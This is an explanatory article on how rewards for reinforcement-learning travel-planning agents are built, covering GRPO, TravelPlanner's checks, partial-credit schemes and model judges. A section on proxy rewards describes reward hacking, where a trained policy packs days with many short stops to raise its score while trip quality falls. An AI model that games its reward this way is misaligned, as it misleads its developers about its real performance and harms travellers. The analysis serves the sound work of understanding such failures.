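# Reward signals for travel-planning agents: how they are built, how they can be gamed, and whether they serve travellers

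## What a travel-planning agent is trained to do, and why no itinerary is the correct answer

A travel-planning agent is a program built around a large language model that turns a traveller's request into an itinerary, which is a dated, ordered plan of transport, lodging and activities. The language model holds no current timetables or room prices, so the program lets it send structured requests, known as tool calls, to outside services such as a flight search and read the responses. Trip.com, an online travel agency, and DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, run such agents in their products.

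Developers first built these agents by writing detailed instructions for a general-purpose model. Since 2025 several teams have instead trained the model for the task by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, a scoring function gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward for an arithmetic problem can come from an answer key, but most of the difficulties with rewards for travel planning arise because a trip has no such key.

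### One request, from message to itinerary

*DeepTravel* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a real request from DiDi's business-travel app. A traveller is going from Suzhou to the Wuhan Conference Center on 26 June, must arrive before 3 p.m., and would like to stay near the river. The agent first generates reasoning text that restates these needs and plans a search for direct high-speed trains leaving before noon, allowing an hour to cross the city. It then runs a train search with three fields filled in (Suzhou, Wuhan and the date), and the service returns several trains. After generating more reasoning text, it searches for hotels in Wuhan, with check-in on 26 June and check-out on 27 June.

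The finished itinerary lists two trains, the G3124 at 06:54 to Wuhan Station and the D3056 at 08:06 to Hankou Station. It also lists two hotels, one 233 metres from the riverfront and the other with river-view rooms, and includes reminders to book a shuttle and confirm the room. Even in this short exchange, the agent had to guess the length of stay, which the traveller never mentioned, and it searched for hotels for one night.

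One complete attempt of this kind is a trajectory. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, write it as

H = (q, τ₁, a₁, o₁, τ₂, a₂, o₂, …, τ_T, a_T)

where q is the request, each τ a stretch of reasoning, each a an action (usually a tool call) and each o the response. The last action, a_T, is the itinerary. The successful trajectories that Wu and colleagues collected as training examples averaged 9.2 tool calls and about 10,300 tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes.

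Training requires thousands of trajectories, and live booking services are poorly suited to it because prices change between calls and the services limit how often a client may query them. Developers therefore use a sandbox, a stored copy of tool data that gives repeatable responses. Ning and colleagues built a sandbox that refreshes its data every 24 hours and handled 12,883 tool calls in a single pass through 500 training requests. When they trained against the live services instead, tool calls failed more often and the reward did not clearly improve.

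### How reinforcement learning changes the agent

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next output given everything so far. *Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a LinkedIn project, defines the state as the whole history of instructions, request, tool calls and responses, and an action as the next token. Its model receives one reward, r, when the itinerary is complete, and training searches for the weights θ that maximise the expected reward.

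This search can only reinforce successes that occur, and a small model almost never succeeds before training. On a standard set of 1,000 test requests, the 7-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues started from completed 0.1%. Most teams therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example outputs. Wu and colleagues had a stronger model attempt 5,000 synthetic requests, kept the 1,198 trajectories that succeeded and followed the required format, and trained their smaller models to reproduce them. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's completion rate to 19.7%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.8%. They deliberately kept the imitation stage small so that the model's attempts would still vary enough for reinforcement learning to favour some over others. When Ning and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, human reviewers passed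 48% of the resulting agent's itineraries, compared with 70% for the agent trained with both stages.

All three teams use or adapt the same algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each request the current policy produces a group of trajectories, eight in all three projects, and the scoring function gives each one a reward. GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

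The advantage of trajectory i is its reward minus its group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the reward is 1 for a successful itinerary and 0 for a failure, and two of the eight succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 and each failure one of −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens that the model wrote in the two successes and lowers it for those in the six failures, in proportion to their advantages. A clipping rule limits how much the training objective can gain from changing a token's probability in any one update.

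Every token in a trajectory carries the same advantage, so training on a failed attempt makes a sensible hotel search in it less likely, along with the mistake that caused the failure. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the request contributes nothing to training. Ning and colleagues discard groups whose rewards hardly differ, and they save requests on which every attempt failed to retry once the policy has improved.

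Dividing by the standard deviation also creates what the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a bias towards requests with little variation in outcome. A lone success among eight has an advantage of 2.65, while each success in an evenly split group has an advantage of 1. Some researchers drop the division, which reduces these figures to 0.875 and 0.5. However, this gives less weight to the rare success at a hard request, which may be the most useful example in the batch.

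For travel planning, the most important feature of GRPO is that it compares attempts only with one another. Even if all eight itineraries are dull, it reinforces the ones that score above the group's average reward. The reward is a single number, so it must reflect everything the traveller cares about.

### What code can check and what it cannot

A short program can check much of the Wuhan itinerary. It can look up whether the G3124 appears in the search results with a 06:54 departure, whether its arrival time plus the transfer is before three o'clock, and whether the hotel has a room on the 26th. For a sightseeing trip, it can compare each museum visit with the opening hours, add up the prices and confirm that no event starts before the previous one ends. These are hard constraints, meaning that the traveller cannot use a plan that breaks one.

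A program cannot look up whether a traveller would give up an hour's sleep to arrive at one station rather than another, or whether a river view is worth a longer ride to the conference. These preferences are soft constraints, which a plan can meet to different degrees and which matter more to some travellers than to others. Ning and colleagues therefore call travel planning open-ended, in contrast to mathematics, where a verifier can compare the result with a known answer, though "partly verifiable" is a more exact description.

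Some qualities of an itinerary require both measurement and judgement. Code can count the hours of activity in a day or measure how far apart the stops are, but somebody has to decide how many hours are too many. *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a project at Trip.com, uses rules for the density of a schedule and the geographic clustering of its stops. It uses a model judge, a language model that scores outputs, for questions such as whether a plan includes a city's iconic landmarks.

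Their work also offers the best available measure of how much people disagree about itineraries that pass basic checks. They recruited 203 travel experts, assigned them to destinations they knew, and showed them 1,468 pairs of itineraries in which both plans had passed checks on format and common sense. Three experts judged each pair. Any two of them agreed 71.69% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 59% of pairs. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since two plans can be nearly equal and annotators can be careless, and noise can't be distinguished from taste using agreement rates alone. The distinction matters little to someone building a reward, because either way even professionals don't supply a single ranking that could serve as the answer key. The experts were also judging on behalf of a traveller they had never met.

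### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Because nobody can compute a traveller's satisfaction during training, developers substitute something they can compute. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r*(x, y) for the true value of output y in response to request x, and r̃(x, y) for the measurable score that stands in for it, the proxy reward. The difference between them is the proxy gap:

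Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

GRPO responds only to reward differences within a group, so a constant gap between r̃ and r* would do no harm. Problems arise when r̃ ranks two itineraries differently from r*.

Suppose a developer awards one point for every attraction in a day's plan, provided that the visit falls within opening hours and leaves time to reach the next stop. An untrained model often leaves days half empty, so among its plans a higher score tends to mean a better trip. Training then shifts the model towards days with nine twenty-minute stops. Such a day passes every check and scores nine, while a day with four stops that the traveller would enjoy scores four. The code has no bug, but the model is reward hacking, meaning that the proxy reward rises while the trip quality it stands for stays the same or falls.

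*Correlated Proxies* (2024) bases its definition on the same pattern. It treats a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one over the behaviour of some starting policy. Optimising the proxy can break that correlation and leave the true reward lower than before training. An auditor who checks whether a reward agrees with travellers on a sample of existing itineraries is therefore testing it on the wrong population, because training will move the policy towards itineraries that the sample hardly contains.

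In theory, there is little hope of a proxy that is safe in every case. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. The paper proves that, over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, two rewards that rank policies differently meet this condition only if one of them is constant, which would make it useless for training. This set includes many policies that no training run would reach, so the result does not rule out any particular itinerary reward. But a builder has to argue that a proxy is safe over the range of behaviour that training is likely to produce.

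Checking outputs with code reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Wang and colleagues point out that programmatic checks are objective but narrow, and that any simple evaluator gives many different outputs the same score. The most influential travel benchmark is an example.

### TravelPlanner: success as meeting every constraint

The 1,000 test requests mentioned above come from *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks for comparing systems, that appeared in early 2024. It has 1,225 requests in total and a sandbox of nearly four million records, most of them flights. The agent has six search tools, for cities, flights, driving distances, restaurants, attractions and accommodation, and a notebook for saving results.

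A program generated each request by picking a departure city, a destination and dates at random, setting the trip at three, five or seven days, and adding about one to three stated needs. GPT-4 then wrote the request in natural language. Twenty graduate students wrote a reference plan for each request to make sure that at least one feasible plan existed.

Scoring rests on thirteen kinds of check. Eight concern what Xie and colleagues call commonsense constraints, which the request leaves unsaid: every detail must come from the sandbox, nothing essential may be missing, activities must take place in the city where the traveller is, the route between cities must be reasonable, restaurants must not repeat, attractions must not repeat, modes of transport must not conflict, and each stay must meet the property's minimum number of nights. The other five concern needs that the traveller stated: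 budget, room rules, room type, cuisine and transport. Xie and colleagues reserve the term "hard constraint" for these five, which is narrower than the usual sense of any condition that makes a plan unusable. The success rule is all or nothing:

success = 1 if every applicable check passes, and 0 otherwise

Under such a rule, an agent that passed each of twelve checks with an independent probability of 0.9 would succeed on only 28% of requests. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model in the original tests, delivered a plan for 93.1% of the test requests and passed 63.3% of the individual commonsense checks, but met every constraint on only 0.6% of requests. One of its plans put the traveller on an 08:20 flight home from Houston and then scheduled a museum, a park and lunch in Houston.

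Scores have risen sharply since then. *TripTailor* (2025), a later benchmark, reports 20.6% for a language model with external checkers and 97% for a method combining a language model with algorithmic planning. Agents that plan without such a solver took longer to improve. In September 2025, Zhu and colleagues reached 56.9% using reinforcement learning with partial credit for constraints met along the way, while GPT-5 scored 21.2%. Wu and colleagues reached 62.8% in March 2026.

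One of the benchmark's own reference plans is a reason for some caution about what a perfect score would mean. Five people with pets want a week in three Colorado cities, starting from Indianapolis. On the first day, the plan has them drive 2,132 kilometres, which takes 19 hours and 21 minutes, and then go to dinner in Grand Junction. On the last day, they have breakfast in Denver and drive home for 15 hours and 37 minutes. The annotators accepted a plan only if it met every constraint, so this one counts as a full success. A reward built on the success rule would give it the same score as any less tiring plan that also passed.

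The rule is wrong in other ways too. None of the thirteen checks covers opening hours, so an itinerary can pass even if it includes a visit to a closed museum. A plan with two breakfasts at the same café fails outright, although many travellers would be happy with it. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people define common sense differently and that the criteria reflect their own consensus.

### What travellers actually ask for

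TravelPlanner's requests are written like specifications, with a budget, a room type and a list of cuisines. Trip.com's planning page lets users choose a destination and a duration, and tick preferences from a list or type free text. To see what people supply in practice, Qu and colleagues analysed more than 300,000 of these requests from one month, with users' consent.

| Share of requests | What the traveller supplied | What a reward built from stated constraints can check |
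|---|---|---|
| 39.3% | Destination and duration only | The right place for the right number of days |
| 38.3% | Free text | Whatever a person or a model first translates into a rule |
| 22.4% | Preferences ticked on a detailed list | Each ticked preference |

These shares describe one company's users and one page design. A form that accepts a request after two choices will collect many two-choice requests, and the same people might give more detail in a chat window. Still, fewer than a quarter of these travellers gave the kind of detail that a constraint-based benchmark relies on.

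For the largest group, a reward built only from stated constraints stops working almost at once. Suppose a request asks for five days in Rome, and the policy produces eight itineraries that are all five days long and all in Rome. Each earns a reward of 1, so the mean is 1, every rᵢ − mean(r) is 0, and every advantage is 0. GRPO learns nothing from the request, although one itinerary may be pleasant and another exhausting. Adding unstated rules about opening hours and travel times restores some signal, but only until the policy satisfies those as well. Every itinerary then earns the same reward again, and the remaining differences are the ones a traveller would notice.

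One remedy is to supply the missing preferences. For one part of their benchmark, Qu and colleagues took real requests that contained only a destination and a duration, and added a budget, a pace or a set of interests drawn from a fixed list. The evaluator can then score whether an agent follows the preferences, but they are not those of the people who made the requests.

A fixed set of fields can't represent some free-text requests, such as one for a Harry Potter trail. Qu and colleagues also mention requests to fit a trip around a meeting or to follow a day-by-day list of sights. To see how much rules alone would miss, they ranked a set of planning systems twice, by their full score and by its rule-based parts, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which runs from 1 for identical order to −1 for reversed order. τ was 0.85 on the minimal requests with attached preferences, but −0.07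 on free-text requests, where the two rankings were almost unrelated. The full score includes a model judge's rating of whether the plan fulfils the request, so the comparison measures how far the rules depart from that rating. Travellers might have ranked the systems differently.

An agent could also ask travellers about preferences they haven't stated. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) presents a benchmark drawn from real user requests, and one of its three parts tests whether an agent can bring out such preferences over several turns of conversation. A reward that checks only the constraints in the traveller's opening message gives no credit for a good question, because the answer isn't among those constraints.

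## Rewards from rules that code can check

To build a reward from rules, a developer writes each constraint as a pass-or-fail test, then chooses a formula to combine the results into one number. Writing the tests is mostly ordinary programming, although some contain debatable judgements about what makes a good trip. Choosing the formula is harder, because it determines which imperfect plans the model learns from.

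### Turning a constraint into a test

Bui, Li and Liu (2026), in *HiMAP-Travel*, set out TravelPlanner's thirteen checks in a form close to code. The budget check adds up the cost of each day d:

Σ_d (transport_d + people × meals_d + lodging_d) ≤ budget

The prices come from the database, so a model can't pass by understating a fare. The cuisine check requires at least one meal of every cuisine the traveller asked for.

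Even tests this simple involve decisions. If a traveller asks not to share a room, the code has to accept both a private room and an entire home. The evaluator accepts a partial match on the name of a hotel or restaurant, because names vary in spelling and a stricter rule would fail a good plan over a missing word. It requires an exact match on the city and state, because a looser rule would let some invented places through.

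The tests also need labelled fields, whereas travellers read prose. Zhu and colleagues make the model write its itinerary directly as JSON, a text format for structured data. Wu and colleagues let the model write prose, to keep the plans readable, and use a second language model to extract the fields. They found that its extractions closely matched human annotations on a sample of plans. Still, this reward depends on a model as well as on rules, and if the extractor misses a breakfast, the code marks the plan as incomplete.

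Some checks need a numerical threshold, and the choice of threshold is partly a matter of taste. *Behavior2Trip* (Cheng, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 checks drawn from business practice at a large Chinese travel platform. They cover opening hours, which TravelPlanner's checks do not. They also allow at most four attractions and two hours of local transport a day, forbid idle gaps of more than two hours between 09:00 and 21:00, and require hotel check-in after 18:00. If a family wants to check in at 15:00 and rest until dinner, a plan that suits them will fail the checks on check-in time and idle gaps.

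### Turning the results into a number

One of TravelPlanner's easier requests is for a three-day trip for one person from Washington to Myrtle Beach, from 13 to 15 March 2022, for no more than $1,400. Nine checks apply, the eight commonsense ones and the budget. Suppose the agent's plan passes the commonsense checks but includes $250 for flights, $190 for meals and $990 for two nights' lodging. The total is $1,430, so the plan fails the budget check by $30.

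An all-or-nothing reward gives this plan 0. Equal partial credit gives it 8/9, or 0.89. A developer could also put a gate before the partial credit, for example by requiring that the plan is complete and every place in it exists, and then score the remaining seven checks. The plan passes this gate and scores 6/7, or 0.86.

The gate matters more if the fault is different. Suppose the plan is within budget but the agent has invented the hotel, and the other checks still pass:

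| Reward | $30 over budget | Invented hotel |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Equal partial credit for nine checks | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Gate on completeness and existence, then partial credit for seven checks | 0.86 | 0 |

The traveller could repair the first plan by choosing a cheaper dinner, but the second leaves them with nowhere to sleep. Only the gated reward distinguishes the two. TravelPlanner's evaluator has a similar rule under which a plan that is incomplete or contains an invented place automatically fails the traveller's stated needs as a group. This is reasonable because code can't look up the price of an invented hotel.

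The choice also affects how much the model can learn. If none of eight attempts passes every check, an all-or-nothing reward gives eight zeros, and the model learns nothing from that request under GRPO. With partial credit, an attempt that overspent by $30 may score well above the other seven, so training makes plans like it more likely. This helps a weak model improve, but it also reinforces a plan the traveller may be unable to afford.

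### Planner-R1's reward

Zhu and colleagues combine a gate with adjustable partial credit. Their agent, Planner-R1, can take up to 30 steps and use seven tools, including a calculator that they added to TravelPlanner's search tools. They don't discount the reward for longer attempts.

The gate concerns format. An itinerary must be a list of days, each with fields for the city, transport, attractions, lodging and three meals, and the transport entry must give details such as the mode, duration and cost. A plan that breaks this schema earns nothing, however good its contents. Otherwise the reward is a weighted sum of five terms:

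r = schema × (λ₁c + λ₂h + λ₃C + λ₄H + λ₅P)

Here c is the fraction of commonsense checks that the plan passes and h the fraction of the traveller's stated needs that it meets. C is 1 if every commonsense check passes, H is 1 if the plan meets every stated need, and P is 1 if both are true. Zhu and colleagues compare three sets of weights:

- **Dense:** all five weights are 1, for a maximum of 5.
- **Category-level:** only C, H and P count, for a maximum of 3.
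- **Final-pass:** only P counts, for a maximum of 1.

They also try a curriculum, which starts with the dense reward, moves to the category-level one and finishes with the final-pass one.

The Myrtle Beach plan that overspends by $30 has c = 1, h = 0, C = 1, H = 0 and P = 0. It earns 2 under the dense reward, 1 under the category-level reward and 0 under the final-pass reward. If the plan stayed within budget but repeated a restaurant, it would have c = 7/8, h = 1, C = 0, H = 1 and P = 0, and its dense reward would be 2.875. Overspending is probably the worse fault, but the gap is this wide only because the budget is this traveller's only stated need. If the traveller had stated four needs, a plan that failed only on budget would have h = 3/4 and earn 2.75, almost as much as the plan that repeated a restaurant.

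### Whether the variants share an optimal policy

Zhu and colleagues state that all of these weightings preserve the same optimal policy. This is true if a policy can always find a plan that passes every check. Such a plan earns the maximum reward under all three weightings, and any other plan earns less. Each request has at least one such plan, so the optimal policies under each weighting are those that always find one.

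The usual guarantee for reward shaping is stronger. It comes from a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, whose paper Zhu and colleagues cite. The theorem covers intermediate bonuses that add up to the same total over every complete attempt at a request. Adding such bonuses cannot change how any two policies compare. Planner-R1's partial credits depend on the final plan, so their total varies between attempts and they can change the ranking of imperfect policies.

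Suppose that, for the Myrtle Beach request, policy A always returns the plan whose only fault is the repeated restaurant, while policy B returns a perfect plan half the time and one that breaks the schema the other half.

| Average reward | Policy A: always one repeated restaurant | Policy B: perfect half the time, unreadable otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.875 | 2.5 |
| Category-level | 1 | 1.5 |
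| Final-pass | 0 | 0.5 |

Policy A scores higher than policy B under the dense reward, even though A never passes every check, and it would continue to do so until B's success rate reached 57.5%. Policy B scores higher under the other two rewards. Skalse and colleagues' theorem would lead one to expect this kind of disagreement between proxy and target.

Policy A may be the right choice, because many travellers would rather have a reliable plan with a repeated restaurant than an even chance of getting no usable plan. Choosing partial credit is therefore a judgement about which failures are tolerable, as well as a way to aid training. No policy trained in the experiments below passed more than 62.8% of test requests, so failures were common enough for this choice to matter.

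Planner-R1's larger model may show the effect. Training with the dense reward led it to meet a larger share of individual stated needs than training with the final-pass reward (74.2% versus 60.8%), but it passed every check on slightly fewer requests (42.3% versus 44.3%). The confidence intervals are wide (±16.6 points for the 60.8% figure), so this is only suggestive.

### Sparse and dense rewards in training

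Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 billion (8B) and 32 billion (32B) parameters on 180 TravelPlanner requests, starting from the released models. They repeated the 500-step training run five times for each setting. Wu and colleagues later used 1,000 synthetic requests to compare the same four reward schemes on smaller Qwen2.5 models that had already been through SFT. The table gives the percentage of TravelPlanner's 1,000 test requests on which each model passed every check.

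| Reward | 8B, no SFT | 32B, no SFT | 1.5B after SFT | 3B after SFT | 7B after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.0 | 0.6 | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| Dense | 39.9 | 42.3 | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| Category-level | 13.3 | 44.1 | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Final-pass | 0.0 | 44.3 | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| Curriculum | 27.1 | 47.0 | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 |

The 8B model usually collapsed when trained with sparse rewards. This happened in all five runs with the final-pass reward and in three of the five with the category-level reward. Zhu and colleagues conclude that smaller models depend more on partial credit, but the even smaller 1.5B model learned well from the final-pass reward.

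The likely explanation is how often each model succeeded before training. After SFT, the 1.5B model passed 6.9% of requests. If all requests were equally hard, a group of eight attempts would contain at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − 0.069)⁸, or 44%. The 32B model started at 0.6%, which gives a probability of about 5%. With 16 requests in each update, roughly half of the 32B model's early updates would have contained a success. The untrained 8B model didn't produce a single valid plan on the test set, so a reward for complete success had almost nothing to reinforce. Builders can estimate the same probability for their own model before deciding whether to give partial credit.

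The two studies disagree about which models benefit from a curriculum. Wu and colleagues found the curriculum best for their two smaller models and worst for the largest, and concluded that small models need staged guidance while larger ones can use the dense reward directly. In Planner-R1, the curriculum did worse than the dense reward for the 8B model and had the highest average for the 32B model, though the 32B margin was not statistically significant. "Small" and "large" also mean different sizes in the two studies, since Wu and colleagues' largest model is smaller than the smallest in Planner-R1.

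Some of this disagreement may be noise. Wu and colleagues report one figure per setting, without intervals. The best reward at each model size beat the final-pass reward by 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points. With 1,000 test requests, the difference between two such pass rates has a standard error of about 2 points from sampling alone. Variation between training runs adds to this, and in Planner-R1 the 95% intervals for the 32B model ranged from ±7 to ±14 points. Wu and colleagues' results therefore don't establish their conclusion that a final-pass reward is worse than the alternatives once a model has had SFT.

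Longer training narrowed the gap between Planner-R1's two models. With the dense reward, the 8B model reached a pass rate of 56.4% after 3,000 steps, and the 32B model reached 56.9% after 2,000. The smaller model needed about 3.5 times less computation to reach 90% of the larger one's peak. Size mattered much more between 1.5B and 7B, where the pass rate with the dense reward nearly doubled.

A dense reward can also damage abilities that it doesn't measure. Wu and colleagues tested their models on seven sets of factual questions that require searching Wikipedia. The 7B model's average accuracy fell from 41.9% after SFT to 36.7% after training with the dense reward, but rose to 42.9% after training with the category-level reward. Zhu and colleagues used different tests and found mostly stable or improved scores after 2,000 steps. After 3,000 steps of training on one travel benchmark, however,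 their 8B model's score on a separate trip-planning test had dropped from 12.9% to 10.7%.

### Training data, algorithms and tool failures

Wu and colleagues also varied the number of training requests while holding the number of updates roughly constant. With the 3B model and the curriculum reward, increasing the set from 100 requests to 1,000 raised the pass rate from 37.5% to 49.9%. Doubling the set to 2,000 added only 0.9 points, and average accuracy on the factual questions fell from 35.0% to 32.2%. They recommend about 1,000 requests, but Planner-R1 reached a pass rate of 56% with 180 requests and much longer training, so 1,000 are not always necessary.

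The difficulty of the training requests had a larger effect. Training only on hard requests, which combine several needs, produced a pass rate of 25.9%, compared with 45.3% for easy requests alone and 49.9% for a mixture. Successful attempts at hard requests are rare, so the sparser stages of the reward have little to reinforce. The model trained on hard requests passed all the commonsense checks on 48.4% of test requests, compared with 83.0% for the model trained on the mixture.

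Wu and colleagues then compared GRPO with two more elaborate algorithms. DAPO discards groups in which every attempt has the same reward, and ARPO starts additional branches at points where the model is uncertain. For the 1.5B model, the pass rate rose from 30.1% with GRPO to 36.9% with DAPO and 37.5% with ARPO. At 7B, GRPO did best, with 62.8% against 58.4% for DAPO and 58.3% for ARPO, and ARPO used almost 50% more computing time. They infer that stronger models need less help with exploration. But they used the category-level reward for the 1.5B and 3B models and the dense reward for the 7B model, so the denser reward may partly explain the different result at 7B.

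Even when the rules are correct, unreliable tools can make the reward wrong. When Wu and colleagues made tool calls fail at random during training, the 3B model tolerated a failure rate of up to 5%, but its pass rate on a reliable test system fell clearly at 10%. The reward can penalise the model for a fault in the sandbox, for example when a sensible plan scores badly because a hotel search failed.

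### Dividing the reward between a coordinator and day planners

All the rewards described so far score the whole itinerary with one number, so a bad hotel on day two also lowers the reward for a well-planned first day. Bui and colleagues divide both the work and the reward. A coordinator reads the request, chooses the cities and suggests a budget for each day, and separate day planners then work in parallel. The same model fills every role, with different instructions. If a day planner finds its task impossible, it reports the reason and the coordinator revises the allocation, for up to three rounds.

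The rewards for the two roles are:

coordinator = 0.8 G + 0.2 E − 0.1 N

day planner = 0.7 G + 0.3 L + 0.15 F

G is a shared score for the finished trip. It combines a point for validity, credit for preferences and a penalty that grows with overspending, so unlike TravelPlanner's budget check, it distinguishes a plan that is $30 over budget from one that is $300 over. E rewards the coordinator for extracting the traveller's constraints correctly, and N is the number of planning rounds. L scores the individual day, and F is 1 if the day planner runs into a violation within its first five tool calls.

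Suppose the trip fails because the second day's planner can't find a suitable hotel, and G = 0. The first day's planner still earns 0.3 if its day is sound and has L = 1. The second day's planner earns 0.15 if the problem emerges within five calls and nothing if it emerges after twelve. GRPO compares attempts within each role, so this difference affects what the model learns about planning a day.

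Bui and colleagues supplement the reward with a shared ledger that records spending and bookings while the day planners work, and rejects any booking that would exceed the total budget or repeat a venue. A developer can block violations of constraints like these as they happen instead of waiting for the model to learn to avoid them.

Bui and colleagues trained on TravelPlanner's 45 official training requests. Their 8B system passed 52.65% of the test requests, against 43.98% for a single agent that planned the days in sequence, with the same base model, tools and training algorithm. Its results also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.48 points instead of 7.18. But the comparison changes the architecture, the ledger and the reward together. They removed only one part of the reward on its own, the bonus for early detection. Without it, the pass rate on 180 validation requests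 fell from 52.78% to 50.1%, a difference of about five requests, and the average planning time rose from 72 to 108 seconds.

Some of their figures also conflict. The share of validation plans that meet the budget is 71.2% in one table and 95.2% in another, and the pass rate without the ledger is given as both 43.2% and 41.2%. The case for dividing the reward is therefore weaker than the headline gain suggests. Planner-R1's 8B model reached 56.4% with a single reward for the whole itinerary, although it trained on four times as many requests.

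### Penalising invalid calls

Cheng and colleagues add a penalty for mistakes made on the way to the itinerary. Their agent receives a short request together with a record of the user's past clicks, favourites and bookings, and must infer preferences such as a liking for spicy food. The requests come from the platform's logs, but a language model generated the behaviour records by playing users with assigned preferences. The agent can search for places and transport, and can store notes in a memory and read them back. Its reward is:

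r = format × (commonsense + preference) + penalty

The format term is 1 for a correctly structured plan and 0 otherwise. The penalty is −1 if any tool or memory call returns an error and 0 otherwise.

A plan that scores 0.6 for commonsense and 0.4 for preference earns 1.0 if every call works. A single malformed search reduces the reward to 0, even if the agent corrects the mistake immediately, and more errors don't lower it further. An agent that makes no invalid calls but returns an unreadable plan also earns 0. The penalty is crude, but without it the 8B agent tended to repeat failing calls, and the share of requests for which it delivered a plan fell from 96.5% to 86.7%. The share of plans passing every check fell only from 4.75% to 4.32%.

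Cheng and colleagues used 9,000 training examples and 2,400 test examples at three levels of difficulty. On average, their 14B agent passed every check on 6.2% of test requests, compared with 3.2% for the same model after supervised fine-tuning. The gain was largest at the hardest level, at 5.0% compared with 0.3%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that imitation can teach the commonsense rules, which are the same for everyone, but not how to adapt to each user's preferences. On TravelPlanner, the 8B agent passed 9.0% of requests, compared with 1.5% for GPT-4.1.

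At the hardest level, the code passed 5.0% of the 14B agent's plans, while a model judge passed 74.3%. Cheng and colleagues attribute the judge's higher scores to its tolerance of variation in the output. The code probably rejects many plans that travellers would accept, because it applies thresholds such as check-in after 18:00. The judge may also have missed real faults, such as a visit to a closed museum. Without travellers' own ratings, there is no way to tell how much of the gap comes from each kind of error.

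## Using a model judge to check the itinerary against what the tools returned

Coded checks need an itinerary in labelled fields, but much of what a travel agent reads and writes is prose. DiDi's business-travel agent presents its plans as short recommendations under headings, and one of its tools returns web pages. DeepTravel, the system that Ning and colleagues built to train this agent, takes its reward from a model judge. The judge first decides whether the itinerary is feasible, then compares it with what each tool returned. The tool results give the judge something to check against, which it lacks when judging pacing or taste, but the reward can be no more reliable than those results.

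### Keeping the tool data stable

GRPO compares eight attempts at the same request, so all eight should face the same conditions. Live travel services don't guarantee this. Suppose the last cheap seat on a flight sells after only four of the attempts have searched. Those four can stay within the traveller's budget and the later four can't, so the early ones each have an advantage of 1 and the late ones −1. Training then reinforces whatever the early attempts happened to contain. Query limits are another obstacle because every request needs eight attempts.

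DeepTravel's sandbox provides six tools. The flight, train and hotel searches follow the format of DiDi's own app, route planning and place search use DiDi's map service, and web search uses an outside provider. When the agent makes a new search, the sandbox stores the response for later attempts to reuse. It refreshes this data daily, so prices and availability can change during training. A run of 100 training steps took about 30 hours, long enough to include at least one refresh. Attempts in the same group run close together and usually use the same data, but if a request comes up again the next day, the fares may be different.

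Ning and colleagues trained an agent against live services, and its reward didn't clearly improve. The agent faced both failed calls and changing data, and the comparison with the sandbox doesn't separate their effects. Wu and colleagues found that random tool failures at a rate of 10% were enough to make learning slower and more erratic, so failed calls alone may explain part of the difficulty. Even in the sandbox, some tool calls failed, and the judge sometimes failed when it had many attempts to score.

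A sandbox also needs a way to handle searches that it hasn't stored. DeepTravel adds them on demand. *CacheRL* (Islam, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), a system for training small tool-using agents, makes no live calls. It returns the closest stored match or, failing that, a generic response. An agent that asks for flights on 3 July might then receive those for 2 July, and a judge could fail its answer because of a gap in the cache. CacheRL therefore gives the judge's score less weight when the match is approximate, and deterministic checks of the tool calls more. Without this adjustment, performance fell by 17%.

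### The reward, step by step

DeepTravel's trajectory-level judge receives the traveller's request and the finished itinerary, but no tool responses. Its six-question rubric covers whether the answer is complete, reflects the main requirement, has sound logic, meets the other constraints, meets specific requests, and includes a backup plan. If the judge finds that the plan isn't feasible, the reward is 0 and the evaluation stops, which saves computation.

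The judge's prompt lists six verdicts, from "very satisfied" to dissatisfied because the answer is incomplete. The verdict "basically satisfied" covers plans that miss a secondary constraint or a specific request. The reward can only be 0 or 1, so anyone who copies this design has to decide whether such a plan passes.

If the plan passes, a turn-level judge examines the tool responses one at a time. For each, it receives the request, the itinerary and that response, and answers two questions. Did the agent call the tool with sensible parameters? Does the itinerary accurately reflect what the tool returned? For an attempt with n tool responses, the reward is:

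r = F × C₁ × C₂ × … × Cₙ

F is 1 if the trajectory-level judge passes the itinerary, and each C is 1 if the turn-level judge passes that turn. A single failure makes the whole reward 0.

Suppose a traveller wants to fly from Shanghai to Beijing and stay for three nights. The agent searches for a flight, a hotel and a route from the airport. The flight search returns a fare of ¥870, but the agent writes ¥780 in the itinerary.

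| Check | What the judge compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | The request with the complete itinerary | 1 |
| Turn 1, flight search | A returned fare of ¥870 with a quoted fare of ¥780 | 0 |
| Turn 2, hotel search | The returned hotel and price with those in the plan | 1 |
| Turn 3, route planning | The returned travel time with the one in the plan | 1 |

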